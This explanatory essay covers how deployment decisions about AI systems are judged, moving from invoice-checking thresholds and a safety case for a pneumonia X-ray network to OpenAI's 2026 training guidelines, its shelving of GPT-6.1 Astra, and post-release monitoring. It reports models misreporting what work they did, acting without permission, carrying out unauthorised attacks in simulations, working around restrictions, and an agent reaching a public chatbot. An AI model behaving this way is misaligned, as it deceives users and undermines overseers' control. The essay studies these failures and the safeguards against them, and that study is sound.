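The threshold also holds only if checks catch every error. If employees miss one error in five, a check prevents less harm, and the threshold rises to 10/(0.8 × 500) = 2.5%.

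Rare disasters are harder to account for. If one invoice in 100,000 would lead the model to send $2 million to a fraudster, this adds $20 to the average cost of leaving an invoice unchecked, twice the price of checking it. But a test of 10,000 invoices would include no such invoice about 90% of the time.

Errors can also occur together. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices in March, the model may misread all of them that month. The company could then run out of cash even if the error rate for the year stays below 2%. Correlated errors also weaken the test, because 150 invoices from three suppliers are poor evidence about a fourth.

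People may disagree about the costs, too. Hospital staff save time by skipping a check, but the patient suffers if the network misses pneumonia. If a missed case costs $50,000 instead of $500, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the hospital would need about 15,000 clean trials.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that, for the most capable AI systems, any list of worrying scenarios and their warning signs will be incomplete. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This is the same kind of comparison as the one for invoices, but a few hundred trials are not enough to estimate either the risk or the benefits.

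### A safety case for the X-ray network

A hospital needs a way to combine many kinds of evidence, including evidence that cannot be expressed as an error rate. Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case contains a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. A good one also identifies defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the argument if true.

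For the pneumonia network, the claim could be that on films of adults from the hospital's two fixed scanners, the radiologist misses fewer pneumonias with the network than she would alone. A short case might have these parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network reads all important kinds of film well | Error rates by age, sex and scanner on new films | A weak slice that nobody tested, such as patients with pacemakers |
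| Low confidence identifies many of its errors | Error rates at each level of confidence | A scanner update that increases errors but not doubt |
| It does not rely on the metal token | Outputs barely change when evaluators erase or swap tokens | It recognises the hospital by the scanner's contrast instead |
| The radiologist catches enough of its errors | A study of radiologists reading films with and without it | Real shifts are busier than the study |
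| The hospital will notice if performance falls | Regular checks of randomly chosen films | The people checking have already seen the network's answer |

Whoever makes the argument has to explain why these supporting claims are enough. Suppose the radiologist, working alone, would miss pneumonia in 60 of 1,000 films that show it. The network misses 50, of which she catches 20, and she wrongly rejects 25 of its 950 correct flags. Together they miss 30 + 25 = 55, fewer than the 60 she would miss alone, so the claim holds. If she is in a hurry and catches only 10 of the network's misses, they miss 40 + 25 = 65, and the claim fails even though the network is as accurate as before.

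The case must also show that the network receives no other films, such as the portable films with no scanner listed in their records. The hospital could send every film with no listed scanner to the radiologist, or test the network on such films and extend the claim to cover them.

### One-sided evidence

The people who write a safety case usually want their system approved, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. A developer could test the network on twelve slices of the data and report only the ten with good results. The safety case might then be more persuasive than a plain list of scores, but also more misleading.

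One reply is that the structure gives critics something specific to challenge. A reader of the table can ask about pacemakers, whereas a headline accuracy of 95% does not show what the developers left out. Another is that an organisation can appoint someone to argue against approval and require the developers to report every test they ran. But a critic who sees only the finished document cannot find results left out of it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing for others to verify their safety claims. The objection is therefore strongest when the people who wrote the document also control access to the evidence.

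OpenAI adopted some of these remedies in guidelines it published on 28 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Ideally this would amount to a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe the main requirements:

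- **Training tasks:** People and AI agents review the tasks for opportunities to cheat, and the programs that grade the model penalise cheating.
- **Alignment tests:** Developers track how often the model recognises a test and set limits beyond which they will not proceed. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so training does not reward the model for hiding things there.
- **Containment:** Developers use versions of the model itself to look for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it trains.
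- **Monitoring:** Software watches the run, alerts a person on call, and pauses the run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers keep records that an agent cannot alter.
- **Approval:** Several senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The executives in charge of the run are accountable for the case in their performance reviews.

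The guidelines also call for recorded dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the use of many vetoes but would extend veto power to the board and to members of the technical staff. thezvi also suggests that OpenAI should count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

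Everyone on OpenAI's list of veto holders works for the company that wants to train the model, so they may be unwilling to use the veto. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a run could satisfy all of them without showing that the finished model is fit for customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

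Long doubts that the method transfers easily to highly capable AI, because engineers who try to apply it run into unsolved scientific problems. Trouble could arise, for example, with the system boundary. An X-ray network only outputs a number, so the hospital can list everything that number affects. But an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox can affect computers that its designers had placed outside the boundary.

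### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's rules for release predate these guidelines. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

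Other companies have similar rules, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set conditions for halting development or deployment, and companies typically commit to testing models during training, before release and afterwards. METR lists 12 companies whose policies include provisions on accountability and future updates, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

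Companies publish much of their evidence in system cards, such as those Anthropic issued for its Mythos models. To turn a system card into a safety case, a company would have to state what the results are meant to show about a particular use and what finding would overturn that conclusion.

Governments can also contribute evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI. It found two security vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI's experts then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI could have missed this attack if it had tested each safeguard only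 in isolation, which is a good reason to test the whole system that people will use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar approach. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices for managing their risks. AISI offers expertise to help develop standards but does not seek to impose requirements. Under arrangements like these, government experts can find a serious fault, but the company still decides what to do about it.

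### When there is no right answer

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer, but some decisions do not have one. For example, a medic with two badly wounded patients and time to treat only one may have no good option, and experienced medics may disagree about what to do. By 2021 DARPA was working on how to evaluate a decision-maker in such cases.

Turek proposed a method that resembles one from medical imaging. When several radiologists outline the same brain tumour, their outlines differ, so evaluators can compare a program's outline with the whole range. For difficult decisions, the method has five steps:

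1. Evaluators design scenarios and questions that require a choice.
2. A group of reference decision-makers, such as experienced medics, responds to them.
3. Evaluators convert each person's responses into numbers that describe how that person decides, and estimate how these vary across the group.
4. The system under test responds to the same scenarios, and evaluators describe it in the same way.
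5. They calculate how closely the system matches the group.

In Turek's illustration, one decision-maker scores 0.83 for alignment with the group and another scores 0.1. Evaluators could use the same test on a simple rule-based program, an advanced AI system, a person, or a person working with AI.

Suppose the medics choose the patient with the worse injuries in 55% to 75% of the scenarios. By this measure, a system that does so 65% of the time resembles them, and one that does so 95% of the time does not. But the first system might choose the worse-injured patient in the scenarios where nearly all the medics would not, so evaluators would also need measures that take the circumstances into account. Agreement with the medics also doesn't make a decision good, because if they all underestimate the same kind of injury, a system that shares their mistake will score well. A high score could support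 a safety case's claim that the system decides as these medics would, but the safety case would still have to justify the choice of medics.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day it published its guidelines, it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

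Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

The new model was better in another respect, as it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions. A test that counted only finished tasks could therefore have made the new model look like a clear improvement.

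Deceptive reports matter especially for a model meant to work with little supervision. A user who hands over several hours of work relies on the model's summary to decide what to check. If the summary is false, she has to either inspect everything the model did, which may take more time than she saved, or accept errors she has no reason to suspect.

The reported reasons for the decision were about the model's behaviour, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets its thresholds by capability. The decision was also separate from OpenAI's pause in training that month, which followed a 20 September incident involving a different model. OpenAI hoped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and put it through more reinforcement learning.

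Outsiders could not check much of this. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse. Without the tests, the scores and the pass mark, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model narrowly missed or failed badly, or whether models already on sale would have passed. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product is some evidence of a real problem, since a company has little to gain from inventing such a fault. But that reason to believe OpenAI does not apply when it approves a model based on private tests.

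AISI had tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. These results support concern that the Astra models exceed their limits, but they cannot confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse.

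On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model is better at complex professional work and follows users' directions more closely when making documents. To learn whether OpenAI had corrected the faults in version 6.1, evaluators would need to run all three versions on the same tests of honesty and scope, and on new tests that OpenAI had not used during the repair.

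Some outsiders may soon be able to do this kind of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also announced agreements with four independent evaluators that month. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

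The evaluators can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. This addresses the criticism that the evidence is one-sided better than another internal review would, because the evaluators can look for results that OpenAI would not have thought to report. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and they had not yet reported when it announced the agreements.

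OpenAI's leaders also want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

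### Monitoring after release

A decision to use a model rests on evidence from before its release, but conditions can change at any time afterwards. Suppose an update to a scanner doubles the pneumonia network's error rate from 3% to 6%. The hospital rechecks 100 random films a month and investigates if it finds seven or more errors. In any one month, it has a 39% chance of noticing the change. If it rechecks 400 films and investigates at 19 or more errors, the chance rises to about 87%. Either rule raises a false alarm in roughly 3% of months when the error rate is still 3%.

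Agents can also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model worked around restrictions in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but were harmful in combination. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session.

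The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. The replay is weak evidence about other failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. Limited access was useful because it exposed the problem before many people depended on the model.

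By November, OpenAI monitored its frontier models in most internal and external uses, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people use the model widely.

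Outsiders depend on OpenAI to disclose what its monitors find. In September the company began to publish regular reports of AI misbehaviour, starting with six cases. It said that these were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others reported them publicly.

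Monitoring also requires someone who can act on an alarm. In the 20 September incident, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. The automatic pause in OpenAI's new guidelines could shorten such delays. A hospital's software could likewise withhold the network's flags after an alarm, as long as the hospital had enough radiologists to read the films without them.
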